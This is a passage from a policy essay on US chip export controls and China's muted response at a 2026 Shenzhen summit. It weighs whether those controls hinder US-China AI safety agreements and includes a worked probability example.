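American officials had prepared for retaliation, but within about a day of the threat, Xi welcomed Trump at the airport, which he had never done for a foreign leader (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Reuters' account of the trip two days after the meeting mentions no countermeasures, but notes that a trade truce expires on 10 January 2027 and that the two leaders are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

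China responded much more calmly than in autumn 2025, when it announced sweeping rare-earth controls ten days after the affiliates rule took effect. The November curbs are similar to that rule, since both stop Chinese companies from using foreign subsidiaries or suppliers to get around existing restrictions. If every new control led to retaliation on that scale, China should have responded more strongly in November.

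Several things could explain the difference. China was hosting the summit and wanted it to go well. The trade press had been reporting on the rule for months, so it was less of a surprise. Beijing has also been steering its companies towards Chinese chips, and a rule that makes foreign chips harder to rent helps with that, even if it annoys the companies. Or Chinese officials may be waiting. Data centres have until February to get licences, and the officials may want to see how many the bureau refuses before they decide how much the rule matters to them.

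### Two readings of the week

On one reading, controls and safety talks can continue side by side. The two governments went from better communication in May to an incident channel in September and a military pledge in November, while Washington kept tightening its controls. The Bletchley declaration of 2023 and the nuclear pledge of 2024 fit the same pattern. The nuclear pledge came about two weeks before the Biden administration restricted high-bandwidth memory. This history is consistent with McGuire's view that rivals will cooperate where their interests overlap, with or without concessions elsewhere.

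These agreements are further evidence against Paul Triolo's claim that American policy has blocked progress on AI safety. They are still consistent with a weaker claim, that the chip controls prevent only the harder agreements. Everything the two governments have agreed to so far was easy to accept. An incident channel requires them to give up almost nothing, and neither military wants a computer to start a war. A limit on training would require both countries to give up a great deal and admit inspectors, so it would depend much more on trust.

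Some evidence supports this. Beijing objected to the rule partly because it went against what the leaders had agreed, so Chinese officials can cite it as a reason to doubt American promises. At the first AI talks in 2024, the Chinese side wanted to discuss the controls instead of extreme risks. The Center for American Progress worried that complaints about export controls and copied models would take up the time in September. Trump's explanation for Lutnick's delay suggests that at least some American officials think new controls can damage the relationship.

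But the talks could have had little substance for reasons other than the chip controls. Bessent ruled out a pause before they began, and the American proposals he and others described would have left companies free to keep building. China has made open-weight models a central part of its AI strategy and would be reluctant to give them up. Both governments would want to lead in AI even if Nvidia could sell its chips to anyone. The United States doesn't appear to have offered a slowdown, so it is hard to blame the controls for China's failure to accept one.

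The week adds little evidence for either reading. The two differ mainly on how likely agreements with major concessions are, and nobody signed one. A vague pledge like the one in Shenzhen was likely under both. As an invented example, someone might start out thinking the readings equally likely, and give such a pledge an 80% chance under the first and a 70% chance under the second. The pledge should then raise their confidence in the first reading only from 50% to 53%. An agreement to let foreign inspectors into data centres, with chances of 10% and 2%, would instead raise it from 50% to 83%.

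The timing also makes that week a poor test of whether chip controls hinder AI agreements. Officials usually settle most of a summit's results before the leaders arrive, so a rule issued three days earlier could not have changed much. The rule seems to have come out that week largely because of the Megaspeed scandal and the fight between the Treasury and Commerce departments. It was a small addition to four years of controls. If those earlier controls had already used up the trust that a serious agreement needs, the Shenzhen summit would have produced the same modest results without the new rule.

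The next few months should provide better evidence. Joint testing of dangerous models during a period of strict licensing would support the first reading. If Beijing suspended the incident channel and blamed the rule, that would support the second. The best test would be an American offer to license some of the rentals in return for a specific Chinese commitment, such as reports on large training runs, with American companies filing the same reports. Trump can still make that offer because the restrictions are a regulation, which his administration can amend. He might have less freedom if Congress passed its own law on remote access. The House has already passed a bill from Michael Lawler, a New York Republican, that would extend export controls to remote access, according to ABC News.
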